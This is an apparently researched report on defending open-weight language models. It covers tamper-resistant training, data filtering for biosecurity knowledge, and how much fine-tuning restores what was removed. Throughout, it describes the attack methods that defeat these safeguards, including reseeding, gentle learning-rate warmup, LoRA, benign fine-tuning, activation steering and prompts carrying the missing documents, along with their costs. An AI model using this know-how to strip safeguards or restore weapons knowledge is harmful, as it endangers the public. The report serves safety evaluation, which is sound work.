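They began by repeating three of the original 1,000-step attacks with the original code, running each five times and changing only the random seed. The original paper had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third recovered a score of about 45%. The best of the five new runs of each attack scored above 60%, close to Llama 3's score before TAR. An attacker can try several seeds and keep the best result, so a defence that fails on some seeds does not protect the model.

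Other small changes mattered as much:

- Replacing the developers' training program with a widely used standard one made the attacks more reliable.
- A gentler start to the fine-tuning, with very small steps at first, made them succeed consistently. TAR had been making the first few steps of an attack so unstable that the model broke, and the gentle start avoided this.
- On the first released version, wrapping each question in Llama's normal chat format and reading the whole reply raised the biosecurity score from about 25% to over 45%, with no tampering at all. A second version fixed this but became oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

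Averaging across attacks had also hidden a known weakness in TAR. Both teams found that LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the weights, largely defeated it. But only 2 of the 28 biosecurity attacks in the version that Qi and colleagues reviewed used LoRA, so they barely affected the mean.

In the most telling test of TAR, fine-tuning on harmless biology text largely restored the model's WMDP score. TAR was designed to leave this text alone, and the text should not have taught the model anything about weapons, so the knowledge had been there all along. RepNoise, a defence that pushes internal states for harmful text towards random noise, had the same problem. Just 100 harmless examples brought back many of the harmful answers it was meant to prevent.

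Qi and colleagues say some of these defences may still make attacks harder or stop users from removing a safeguard by accident. They want developers to state exactly what a safeguard withstands. They compare this to the ratings for burglary-resistant safes, one of which certifies that a safe will hold for 15 minutes against an expert with common tools.

### What the 2026 defences withstand

An attack on a language model's safeguards can be measured by its budget, meaning the number of fine-tuning steps, the number of examples and the cost. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) gives unusually clear figures for a refusal defence called PATCHER. Like TAR, PATCHER simulates attacks during training, but its attacks are 300 steps long. To save computation, it records how each attack shifted the weights and reuses that shift for the next 1,000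 steps of defensive training. The defensive training took 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training.

The test attack ran for 2,000 steps, with four examples per step, and could change every weight. It used 200 harmful examples mixed with 800 math problems. Afterwards, a 1.5-billion-parameter model with PATCHER gave harmful answers to 18.2% of the prompts in one test set, compared with 56.0% after ordinary safety training alone and 91.2% with TAR. Most of PATCHER's advantage on that test set disappeared when the attacker's harmful examples came from a different dataset, and it also shrank as the attacker used more data.

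Researchers have tested other defences against much smaller attacks. The table gives harmful-answer rates for PATCHER, biosecurity scores for BECON and a harmfulness score on a scale from 0 to 1 for Booster.

| Defence | Model | Attack budget | With the defence | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PATCHER | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 2,000 steps; 200 harmful examples and 800 math problems | 18.2% | 56.0% |
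| PATCHER | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Similar attack, harmful examples from another dataset | 71.4% | 76.1% |
| BECON, added to unlearning | Zephyr 7B | 60 examples from the forget set | 36% | 63% |
| Booster, tuned for this attack | Qwen3 8B | At most 64 steps; 2% of the data harmful | 0.07 | 0.56 |

BECON comes from *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026). The 63% is the score for NPO without the addition. 60 examples brought the model almost back to the 65.5% that Li and colleagues measured before any unlearning, which shows how easily standard unlearning can be reversed. Two other 2026 papers, *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* and *Not All Change Is Damage*, also report additions to RMU that reduce how much of the removed knowledge returns.

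Older methods offered little protection against a modest but more determined attack. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B Instruct by fine-tuning the model for 510 steps of six questions each. Some methods slowed the recovery of the removed knowledge, but only if the attacker chose to train with small updates. Tamper-resistant methods also tend to damage knowledge they should leave alone, according to *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026). That paper's own method is more precise, but full fine-tuning undoes it. A company hosting the model can reapply the method after each customer's fine-tuning, but it cannot do that to downloaded copies.

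The Booster row comes from *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026), the broadest independent comparison. *TamperBench* ran nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, trying 40 settings for each combination and keeping the most harmful result that reduced the model's general ability by no more than 10%. Every model reached a harmfulness score above 0.74, including five with added defences such as circuit breaking and TAR. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but even before any attack it had cut the model's score on a hard knowledge test from about 45% to 18%. Booster did well against the weak attack in the table, but no version of Booster or TAR kept the score below 0.82 against the full-strength attack. The study covers refusals, so it doesn't show how well removing knowledge would withstand attack.

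Hossain and colleagues also cite Casper and colleagues, who found that papers proposing defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while tests by other researchers put the best at several hundred. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), the main study of filtered pretraining data, attacked its models for up to 10,000 steps. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates that this cost about $200, so breaking a defence that survives several hundred steps may cost an attacker only a few dollars. The essay also notes that nobody had rigorously studied how the number of steps needed changes as models grow.

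The number of fine-tuning steps is also only one way to measure an attack. *TamperTest* proposes tracking safety throughout fine-tuning instead of only before and after. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* notes that people running a model themselves may not need to train it at all, because they can manipulate its prompts or internal activity with less effort. Few developers publish results of either kind. Casper and colleagues found no tampering tests in the technical reports for most leading open-weight models. OpenAI's gpt-oss was the only one they knew of whose developer had reported harmful fine-tuning tests before release.

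## How harmful text is filtered out of training data

Developers who filter training data have to find the harmful documents before training starts, whereas they add other safeguards to a pretrained model. Finding these documents is difficult because the corpus can hold hundreds of millions of documents, and the few harmful ones look much like ordinary science. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists cost, filtering errors and damage to dataset quality among the obstacles.

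The most complete public account of a filter is *Deep Ignorance*, by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. Their filter covers only biology. It uses a list of terms to flag suspect documents, which a trained classifier can then review.

### Deciding what to remove

O'Brien and colleagues took their distinction between safe and hazardous biology from the makers of the WMDP test, who had collected 24,453 papers related to its biosecurity questions and 66,360 general biology papers. The filter treats the first set as hazardous and the second as safe. Creating WMDP's data and questions cost more than $200,000. A developer with a real product would also have to decide how to classify borderline material, which O'Brien and colleagues did not address.

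Nearly all of these examples are scientific papers, but the same knowledge can appear on the web in a lecture, a news story or an exam. The researchers therefore had a small Llama model rewrite papers in those three forms. They also had a larger one, Llama 3.3 70B, label about 75,000 web documents. They told it to label borderline cases as hazardous and to lean toward that label for technical text about COVID.

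### A term list as the first pass

To build the list, Llama 3.3 70B read 15,231 of the hazardous papers, extracted scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary writing, and checked whether each term was relevant to biological risk. The researchers kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences in the labelled papers were in hazardous ones, which left 6,178 terms. A published sample includes "filoviruses", the family that Ebola belongs to, but also the more general term "bioinformatics".

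The program flags any document that contains at least two of the terms. Because this is a plain text search, it can cover a huge corpus with little computation and no AI hardware. It flagged 8.42% of about 410 million pretraining documents, or roughly 34.5 million.

A filter's recall is the share of hazardous documents it catches, and its precision is the share of flagged documents that are hazardous. On labelled papers and their rewritten versions, the term list had a recall of 98.0% and a precision of 58.3%. When the researchers added the labelled web documents, recall was 98.2% and precision was 44.0%.

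The second recall figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the term list had already flagged all the web documents in the test. The test therefore could not include a hazardous web page that the list had missed. The researchers did not measure error rates on the real training text, because labelling enough of it would have taken a huge amount of work.

Their labels give a rough idea of the list's precision on the web. Llama 3.3 70B classified only about 8,500 of the 75,000 flagged documents (11%) as hazardous. If that sample is typical, nearly nine in ten web documents that the list flags are harmless.

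### Why most flagged text is harmless

Low precision is normal when the target is rare. Suppose 1,000 documents in a corpus of 1,000,000 are dangerous, and a filter catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It removes 950 dangerous documents and 19,980 harmless ones, and leaves 50 dangerous documents in. The filter classifies about 98% of all documents correctly, but only about 4.5% of the documents it removes are dangerous.

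If b is the share of documents that are dangerous, r the recall and f the share of harmless documents that the filter wrongly flags, then

precision = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b))

When very few documents are dangerous, a filter's precision depends far more on its false positive rate than on its recall. If one document in ten were dangerous, the same filter would have a precision of 84%.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) used a harm classifier to choose which pretraining documents to annotate, then audited 975 that the classifier had rated "severe". The audit confirmed 2.7% as severe and found 61% benign. Typical false alarms were website registration records, spam, source code and safety data sheets. The audit sampled only documents that the classifier had rated harmful, so it did not measure how many harmful documents the classifier had missed.

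### The classifier and its threshold

A second stage can recover much of the harmless text. In the worked example, suppose a classifier reviews the 20,930 flagged documents, clears 90% of the harmless ones and mistakenly clears 2% of the dangerous ones. This leaves 2,929 flagged documents, of which 931 are dangerous, so precision rises to 32%, but 19 more dangerous documents stay in the training data.

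The second stage of the filter in *Deep Ignorance* is ModernBERT-Large, a small language model that the researchers fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled documents. It reads long documents in chunks and gives each chunk a score between 0 and 1. If any chunk scores above a chosen threshold, the filter removes the whole document.

Lowering the filter's threshold removes more dangerous text but also more harmless text. The table shows this for the corpus of 1,000,000 documents, using invented but plausible error rates.

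| Threshold | Dangerous documents caught | Harmless documents wrongly flagged | Total removed | Dangerous share of what is removed | Dangerous documents left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 0.2% | 2,798 | 28.6% | 200 |
| Middle | 95% | 2% | 20,930 | 4.5% | 50 |
| Low | 99% | 10% | 100,890 | 1.0% | 10 |

Moving from the middle threshold to the low one removes 79,960 more documents to catch 40 more dangerous ones, about 2,000 for each.

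O'Brien and colleagues chose a very low threshold, 0.0105, and also tried leaving out the classifier. They trained their models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of richer material in a phase they call annealing. Half of the annealing text came from the web, and the rest was academic papers, Wikipedia and examples of following instructions. The share of documents removed depended heavily on the setup.

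| Filter | Removed in the main phase | Removed in annealing |
|---|---|---|
| Strong: term list alone throughout | 8.42% | 9.36% |
| Weak: term list alone, then list and classifier for annealing | 8.42% | 4.96% |
| Extra weak: list and classifier throughout, threshold 0.5 | 0.94% | 2.02% |

The 0.94% in the last row is close to the 0.93% that Llama's labels imply (11% of 8.42%). By that estimate, the term list alone removed about nine times as much text as was hazardous.

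Even with the classifier, the weak filter's low threshold led it to remove unrelated documents. Random samples included a Wikipedia article about a basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID-19, a news story on oil prices and a programmer's question about protecting C# code. The researchers preferred removing such documents to missing harmful ones. According to EleutherAI's summary, removing around 10% of the data did little harm to performance on most general tests, which persuaded the team that removing too little is the more common worry.

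### Replacing the text and paying for the filter

A model trained on less text may do worse for that reason alone, so O'Brien and colleagues trained every model on the same number of tokens, 550 billion. The filtered models therefore trained on some documents twice. In the weak filter's annealing phase, the researchers replaced the removed documents with ones that the term list had flagged but the classifier had approved. This kept the proportion of scientific text about the same, so the model could still learn ordinary biology.

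The researchers estimated that the full two-stage filter used 0.83% as much computation as training the model, or 0.61% when the classifier read only the annealing data. About 70% of the larger figure went on preparation, mostly on having Llama generate and label examples. A developer has to do this only once, however large the corpus. Running the classifier on the main corpus took only about 0.2% of the training computation, because the term list left it less than a tenth of the documents to read. Reading all of them would have taken roughly 2.6%, assuming documents of similar length.

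These percentages count arithmetic operations on graphics processors. Filtering's share looks larger when measured in time. Filtering took a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips, or about 2,900 chip-hours, compared with about 15,600 for training. Some of the filtering hours may have gone to the text search, which the count of operations leaves out. By either measure, filtering takes a modest amount of computing compared with building a new model.

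### Anthropic's classifier

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) described a filter that Anthropic built to remove harmful text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its classifier was run on the whole corpus, without first using a list of terms to narrow down the text.

The team compared several ways of spotting harmful text. The one that took the least compute searched for names on a list, and another counted words and word pairs. A third trained a "canary" model on harmful material and flagged any document that it predicted much better than an ordinary model did. In the best method, Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged each document against a written description of forbidden content. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, performed almost as well.

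The team scored the methods by F1, which combines precision and recall and reaches 1 only when both are perfect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.96 and the small model 0.94. Sonnet cost too much to run on the full corpus, so the team used the small model. Having Sonnet recheck the text that the small model flagged gave worse results than using the small model alone.

Chen and colleagues think their test data is the likely reason. They had no labelled documents, so they had Claude write them, using answers to ordinary science questions as the harmless set and answers to WMDP questions as the harmful one. Real web pages may look quite different, so an F1 of 0.94 on this test is a poor guide to performance on the actual corpus, as are the recall figures in *Deep Ignorance*. The team also read samples of what the small model had flagged and found them correctly labelled, but they could not use those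 samples to find harmful documents the model had missed.

Anthropic's threshold of 0.939 is not comparable with the other classifier's 0.0105, because each classifier has its own scale. Anthropic's classifier also scored every document, while the other scored only those already flagged as suspect. Anthropic topped up the filtered data from a larger pool so that both models were trained on the same number of examples.

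### Filtering words instead of documents

Harmful passages can sit inside otherwise harmless documents. GPT-2, for example, learned some basic French from snippets quoted in English pages. Rathi and Radford (2026) used this example in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* to argue for filtering individual tokens. Their filter either keeps flagged tokens visible but stops the model from learning to predict them, or replaces them with a placeholder. They tested it on models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. For the same reduction in medical ability, filtering tokens reduced the models' ability in biology less than removing whole documents did.

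Labelling single words is harder than labelling documents, since a word like "virus" can belong to medicine or to computer security. Rathi and Radford used labels from a tool that breaks a larger model's internal activity into recognisable topics, then trained a small classifier that reads the text on both sides of each word. The classifier reached an F1 score of 0.894, compared with 0.812 for one built on ModernBERT-Large.

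Their best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens, and when they flipped more labels at random, filtering quickly became less effective. A lower threshold partly made up for this in larger models, which could relearn ordinary subjects from the remaining text, but it also somewhat reduced general ability.

Rathi and Radford also describe a more fundamental limit. Their classifier detects text about a subject, but the text that gives a model an ability may not mention that subject. As models improve, developers may also struggle to find a labelling model that is clearly more capable than the one they are training.

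### How harmful material gets back in

Harmful text can also enter the training data after pretraining. The annealing data in *Deep Ignorance* contained many academic papers, and the term list flagged a larger share of it than of the main corpus. A developer that filtered only the main corpus would have reintroduced much of the harmful subject matter during annealing.

In October 2026, Moonshot AI removed hacking material from the training data for its open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to The News' *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the material was in the text for a later training stage and in the reinforcement-learning tasks, which reward the model for success. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* adds that the company kept general coding skills. Filtering tasks differs from filtering documents because a task may contain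 only a flawed program, and the model can work out the technique for itself.

Text written by other models, which developers increasingly use for training, can also undermine filtering. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) warns that a tendency of the model that wrote the text can survive a filter that removes every visibly harmful action. That evidence concerns behaviour rather than knowledge, and a chemical recipe would have to appear in the text in some form for a model to learn it. However, when O'Brien and colleagues had Claude rewrite hazardous papers with false facts and trained filtered models on the result, the models unexpectedly often did better on the biosecurity test. The researchers suspect that the biology-related text helped the models guess.

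Text generated by another company's model can also carry that company's restrictions. US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that such training could explain the model's weak hacking scores, since Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests and few answers to them would have reached the training set.

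Once the weights are public, anyone can add back what the filter removed. *DETER* (2026) trained models of up to about 1 billion parameters on text without medical content. The largest needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of a novel, to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. A variant trained against medical text during pretraining needed 2.09 million tokens. Both amounts are small, but broad medical knowledge may be easier to restore than specialist virology.

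### What outsiders can check

Most developers publish little about their filters. EleutherAI wrote in August 2025 that none of the companies that reported filtering for safety had described their method, how much they removed or what effect it had. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, lists duplicates, sexual content and personal data as targets of filtering but gives no amounts or error rates. The developers promise to detect "individual harms" in future training data.

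A model may score low on a knowledge test because its developer filtered the training data or applied unlearning afterwards, or because the model is weak in general. Fine-tuning on harmless text, which brought back what TAR had suppressed, helps to tell these causes apart. In *Deep Ignorance*, training on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' biosecurity scores unchanged.

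To measure what a filter did, outsiders also need an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data. EleutherAI published one. Moonshot compared its release with a similar version that lacked the safety measures, but the published result comes from the company rather than outside researchers.

Access to all of a model's training data would not settle whether the data was clean. *No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of image generators, points out that a dataset with "0%" unsafe images has none only according to the definition used by its labelling program. EleutherAI released its code, models and training data, but withheld the documents it removed and redacted the definitions of hazardous content in its prompts, so outsiders cannot fully check what it counted as hazardous.

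## What filtering did to dangerous knowledge in experiments

Testing a filter properly means training the same model at least twice, with and without filtering the data. Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, said in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that such work is rare in public research because it is slow and expensive. Her team did all the pretraining for the study under a $476,000 computing contract.

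O'Brien and colleagues trained a set of 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without filtering. They trained just long enough for the unfiltered model to answer more than half of WMDP's biosecurity questions correctly. It scored 52.8%, where guessing would score 25%. The model trained with the strong filter, which removed every document that the term list flagged, scored 39.9%. The model trained with the weak filter, which in the final phase of training kept the flagged documents that a classifier cleared, scored 41.2%.

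### Separating knowledge from good guessing

Those scores overstate what the filtered models knew. Always choosing the longest option on this test scores 46%, which is higher than either filtered model's score and requires no knowledge of biology. O'Brien and colleagues therefore built two stricter versions of the test.

For one version of the test, the researchers gave three other language models the answer options without the questions. The models scored between 50% and 55%, about twice the rate of guessing. The researchers then dropped the 405 questions that all three models got right and kept the other 868.

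The other version, called a cloze test, hides the options. The researchers give the model the question and calculate how probable it finds each of the four answers as a continuation. An answer's score is

(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of its n tokens, and the answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. Dividing by n stops short answers from winning just because they multiply fewer probabilities together. A two-token answer with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2 scores −1.15, while a five-token answer with 0.4 for every token scores −0.92 and wins. The researchers left out 197 questions that make no sense without the options, such as those with "all of the above" among the answers.

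| Model | All 1,273 questions | 405 guessable questions | 868 remaining questions | Cloze test (1,076 questions) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

On the cloze test, the filtered models scored about as well as guessing. On the 868 harder multiple-choice questions, they kept roughly half of the unfiltered model's lead over chance. Seeing the answer options probably explains much of the difference between the two results, because a model that knows ordinary biology can rule some of them out. The cloze test is closer to real misuse, since people seeking help with a pathogen wouldn't give the model a list of possible answers. But even the unfiltered model scored only 11 points above chance on the cloze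 test, so there was little knowledge for the filter to remove.

The filtered models might also have scored lower because filtering left fewer multiple-choice questions in their training data. To check this, the researchers trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on 98,764 more multiple-choice documents, after removing any that the term list flagged. Both models gained about two points on the harder biosecurity questions, so the gap of nearly ten points remained.

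The general tests covered academic subjects, physical common sense, everyday situations and reading comprehension. The strongly filtered model scored 1.7 points lower than the unfiltered one on MMLU, the academic test, but almost the same on average across the tests. The weakly filtered model scored seven points higher than the unfiltered one at predicting the last word of a passage. Removing biology text is unlikely to have directly caused that gain, so differences of a point or two between these models probably mean little.

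### Resistance to fine-tuning

Before anyone tampers with the weights, filtering has no clear advantage over safeguards that developers add later. When O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking to their unfiltered model, it suppressed multiple-choice scores slightly better than filtering did, but filtering did better on the cloze test. Circuit breaking also held up better when the prompt contained 16 example questions with answers, while filtering held up better on average against prompts found by an automated search.

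The large difference appeared under fine-tuning. The researchers trained each model on two passes through the hazardous papers behind WMDP, for 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. They did this four times per model, twice changing all the weights and twice using LoRA. They report that filtering withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best post-training safeguards. None of the ten earlier studies in their comparison ran an attack longer than 3,000 steps.

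Filtering did worse in one tampering test, in which the researchers altered the models' internal activity instead of their weights. The filtered models' multiple-choice scores rose, though their cloze scores did not. The researchers suspect the attack taught the models better ways to guess. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it more resistant to this attack and to prompts with example questions. The combination still failed when an attacker fine-tuned the model and also put the missing information in its prompt.

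As the researchers themselves say, 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms. Anyone able to run 100 steps can run several thousand more at little extra cost. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) that one of these fine-tuning runs would cost about $50, less than the $200 in the Effective Altruism Forum essay. They also describe the result less favourably, saying that up to 10,000 steps recovers the lost performance.

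O'Brien and colleagues think data may be a bigger obstacle for attackers than computing. WMDP's data was already expensive to produce, and truly dangerous material could be even harder to collect. This is plausible for knowledge that few people have written down. The difficulty of collecting data offers less protection when the missing knowledge is in published papers that anyone can download, and the researchers say nobody yet understands how the quality of an attacker's data affects the result.

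### Anthropic's smaller effect

Chen and colleagues ran the same kind of comparison at Anthropic, training pairs of models that differed only in whether the data had gone through the company's weapons filter. At what they call a medium model size, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, each with a margin of 0.4 points. They report this as a 33% reduction, because they measure the lead over chance:

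(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 0.67

By the same calculation, the strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed 47% of the lead on the 868 harder questions and all of it on the cloze test. Anthropic's filtering led to about three fewer correct answers per hundred questions, a real but small effect on a model that had little knowledge of the subject to begin with.

The researchers found no significant loss in prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge or ordinary chemistry and biology. At stricter filtering thresholds, the ordinary chemistry and biology scores fell most. Mathematics scores varied too much between thresholds to show a clear pattern.

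In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, a series of short posts, O'Brien called the two teams' results similar. Both teams found that a filter can lower scores on dangerous subjects without obvious damage elsewhere. But Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did not test the claim about tampering, because they left trying to fine-tune the knowledge back in for future work.

### What gpt-oss shows

The least encouraging evidence comes from a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that it has 116.8 billion parameters and was trained on trillions of tokens. OpenAI reused the filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material that it had built for GPT-4o. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI also cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half.

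To measure the effect of this cut, the OpenAI team compared gpt-oss-120b with o4-mini, a hosted model whose biology data had not been halved in the same way. The two models perform about equally on general tests of science and mathematics, so gpt-oss should have fallen behind on biology if the cut had mattered. The team trained both models to stop refusing, so that refusals would not distort the comparison, and found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability predicted. Wallace and colleagues concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins". The one possible benefit they saw was that attackers might also gain little by giving gpt-oss more biology text.

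The comparison between gpt-oss and o4-mini is weaker evidence against filtering than it first appears, because they are separate products and OpenAI did not train an unfiltered gpt-oss. O'Brien's team, by contrast, compared models that differed only in their data. The gpt-oss comparison mainly tests the halving, since Wallace and colleagues don't say whether o4-mini's data also went through the weapons filter.

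Wallace and colleagues also did not train gpt-oss on the filtered documents. Before release, they fine-tuned it to be as dangerous as possible, but they used reinforcement learning on biology problems and web browsing, which is better at improving how a model uses its knowledge than at supplying thousands of missing facts. They list the omission as a limitation and say that further pretraining on the removed documents might have raised the scores more.

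### Why the results differ

The strictness of the filter probably accounts for much of the disagreement. Rathi and Radford have a useful measure for comparing filters, which they call compute slowdown. They measure how well a model trained on filtered data predicts text on the filtered subject, then work out how much less computing an unfiltered model would need to predict it equally well. If a filtered model trained with 1,000 units of computing predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 10, the slowdown is 100.

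In the largest models tested, which had 1.8 billion parameters, removing whole medical documents slowed learning by a factor of about 30, while removing individual medical tokens slowed it by a factor of more than 7,000. Cutting a subject's text in half should slow learning by a factor of about two at most, since the model still reads every kind of document. On that reasoning, the gpt-oss result is what a mild reduction should produce, and is weak evidence about near-complete removal.

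The studies also tested different abilities. WMDP mostly tests specific facts that appear in a small number of papers. OpenAI's tests included finding mistakes in laboratory protocols and explaining why an experiment had failed, which draw on general biology and reasoning that no weapons filter would remove. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. Rathi and Radford removed a whole domain, medicine, and their token-filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. Correct answers to common health questions became at least ten times rarer, and one model wrote that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". A developer that removes only weapons-related biology leaves the model with far more knowledge to reason from.

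The widest disagreement concerns how easily a filtered model relearns. The three studies below define recovery differently, so the table gives that too.

| Study | Model | Removed material | What the researchers tested after fine-tuning | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance* | 6.9 billion parameters | Biosecurity-related text | Answers to WMDP questions | Resistance reported for up to 305 million tokens |
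| *DETER* | 1.03 billion parameters | Medical text | Whether the model predicts medical papers as well as an unfiltered one | Recovery after about 0.1 million tokens |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Protein model, 3 billion parameters | Viral proteins | Whether the model predicts viral proteins as well as an unfiltered one | Recovery after 12–20 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip |

The first two results differ by a factor of about 3,000, and model size can explain at most part of that. A more likely reason is that predicting medical papers is partly a matter of style. A model can quickly learn the vocabulary, abbreviations and layout of a medical abstract, so its predictions improve long before it can answer an expert's question. The attackers in *DETER* also used whichever training settings gave the fastest recovery for each model, while O'Brien's team used one learning rate throughout.

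Filtering's advantage over unlearning also varies. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, the standard unlearning method, while undoing the best form of token filtering took 13 times as many. The tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance* therefore doesn't hold for every subject and every measure of recovery.

### Whether the effect holds as models grow

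In experiments so far, filtering has been more effective in larger models, even though they learn more from the same text and so might pick up a forbidden subject from the few documents that a filter misses. Rathi and Radford found this trend for both kinds of filtering in models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Maiwald and colleagues cite another study that found it in language models of up to 5 billion parameters.

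Their own experiment tested it on models trained on proteins instead of text. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns to fill in missing ones much as a text model learns to predict words. The team trained models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data. They then had the models rank mutations by their effect on a protein and compared the rankings with laboratory measurements, using a correlation that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none.

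Between the smallest and largest sizes, the unfiltered model's correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196, while the filtered model's rose by 0.071. On other proteins, both improved by about 0.23. Filtering thus became more effective with size because the unfiltered models improved faster on viral proteins, though the filtered ones also improved somewhat.

A developer that looks only at the average score can also miss where a filter failed and overestimate what it removed. Most of the lost ability concerned retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, where the correlation fell by 0.342. For the family that includes influenza, it fell by only 0.018.

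Resistance to relearning has not grown as reliably with model size. With the plain document filter in *DETER*, models needed between 100,000 and 130,000 medical tokens to catch up with unfiltered ones, although the largest model was nine times the size of the smallest. The larger models had also trained on more text, so this amount fell from about 0.006% of their pretraining data to 0.0005%. Maiwald and colleagues found that the cost of relearning rose with size, but even for their largest model it was only $47 to $79. They gave models of every size the same amount of training data, which may be why their trend differs. Relearning also slightly worsened their models' predictions for non-viral proteins.

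Another approach uses the removed documents to suppress the model's knowledge. *DETER* trains a model normally on filtered text, but after every 50 steps it takes one step in the opposite direction on medical documents, so that the model predicts them worse. Attacking the smallest model took 3 times as many fine-tuning tokens as with filtering alone, and attacking the largest took 20 times as many. During longer attacks, however, the suppressed models ended up with about the same scores on medical questions as token-filtered models. *DETER* did not test the method on models above about 1 billion parameters.

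Several researchers doubt that filtering will keep working better indefinitely as models grow. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, will need more extensive filtering. They point to evidence that models can infer general knowledge from scattered hints in their training data. Rathi and Radford warn of a possible U-shaped curve, in which filtering becomes more effective with model size up to a point, then less effective as models learn from the few samples that slip through. They add that such a model would have to reason at length about the filtered subject, which would make misuse easier to spot, though only where someone monitors the model.

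### What nobody has tested at frontier scale

No published experiment has compared frontier-sized language models trained with and without a filter. The largest controlled comparison of filtering for dangerous knowledge, *Deep Ignorance*, used models with 6.9 billion parameters. Kimi K3, at 2.8 trillion, is about 400 times as large. The unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance* was also weak for its size. It scored 43.2% on the harder biosecurity questions, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a widely used model only slightly larger, scored 64.6%. The *Deep Ignorance* models also lacked the instruction tuning and reasoning training that ordinary releases receive.

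Public information about large releases does not fill the gap. Biderman told Fortune that the big AI companies have the resources for such experiments but are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining. Developers of open biological models have disclosed more. Maiwald and colleagues note that the genome model Evo 2 was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the protein model ESM3-open without many viral proteins. Filtering made ESM3-open much worse at predicting mutations in viral proteins but hardly worse elsewhere. Other researchers improved some of Evo 2's abilities by fine-tuning it on the excluded genomes, but without an unfiltered version for comparison, they could not tell how much of the lost ability they had restored.

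Researchers don't know whether a frontier model trained on strictly filtered data would still score near chance on a cloze test, or whether it could work out the missing facts through long reasoning. They haven't measured how much compute it would take to train a model of that size on the removed documents afterward. They also haven't tested whether models with low WMDP scores give less useful help to people trying to cause harm. Repeating the comparison with a model like gpt-oss-120b would require a second training run of about 2.1 million chip-hours, more than 130 times what O'Brien's team needed for one of its models.

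## How a filtered model can be given the missing knowledge

A model that never learned a subject may still be able to help with it. Its user can paste documents into the prompt or connect a search tool, and filtering barely hinders this. Someone with the weights can train the model further on the missing subject, though filtering makes this more expensive. A strong enough model might also infer the missing facts from the general science it learned, and filtering's effect on this is unknown.

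### Documents in the prompt

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues tested what happens when the missing information is in the prompt. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from 1,000 abstracts of the hazardous papers behind the WMDP test. Experts were meant to know the answers already, and non-experts were meant to find them hard without the abstract but obvious with it. Each model took the test "closed-book", with only the question, and "open-book", with the abstract in the prompt.

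The filtered models scored close to chance when they answered from memory, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when they could read the relevant material. EleutherAI's summary of *Deep Ignorance* suggests that a small gap remained because a model does best when it can combine what it reads with what it already knows.

The filtered models can still use the missing facts when a prompt supplies them. They learned from hundreds of millions of ordinary documents how to find an answer in a passage, and that skill also works on a virology abstract. With the abstract in the prompt, the models give high scores to the tokens of the right answer even if their weights contain no knowledge of the subject.

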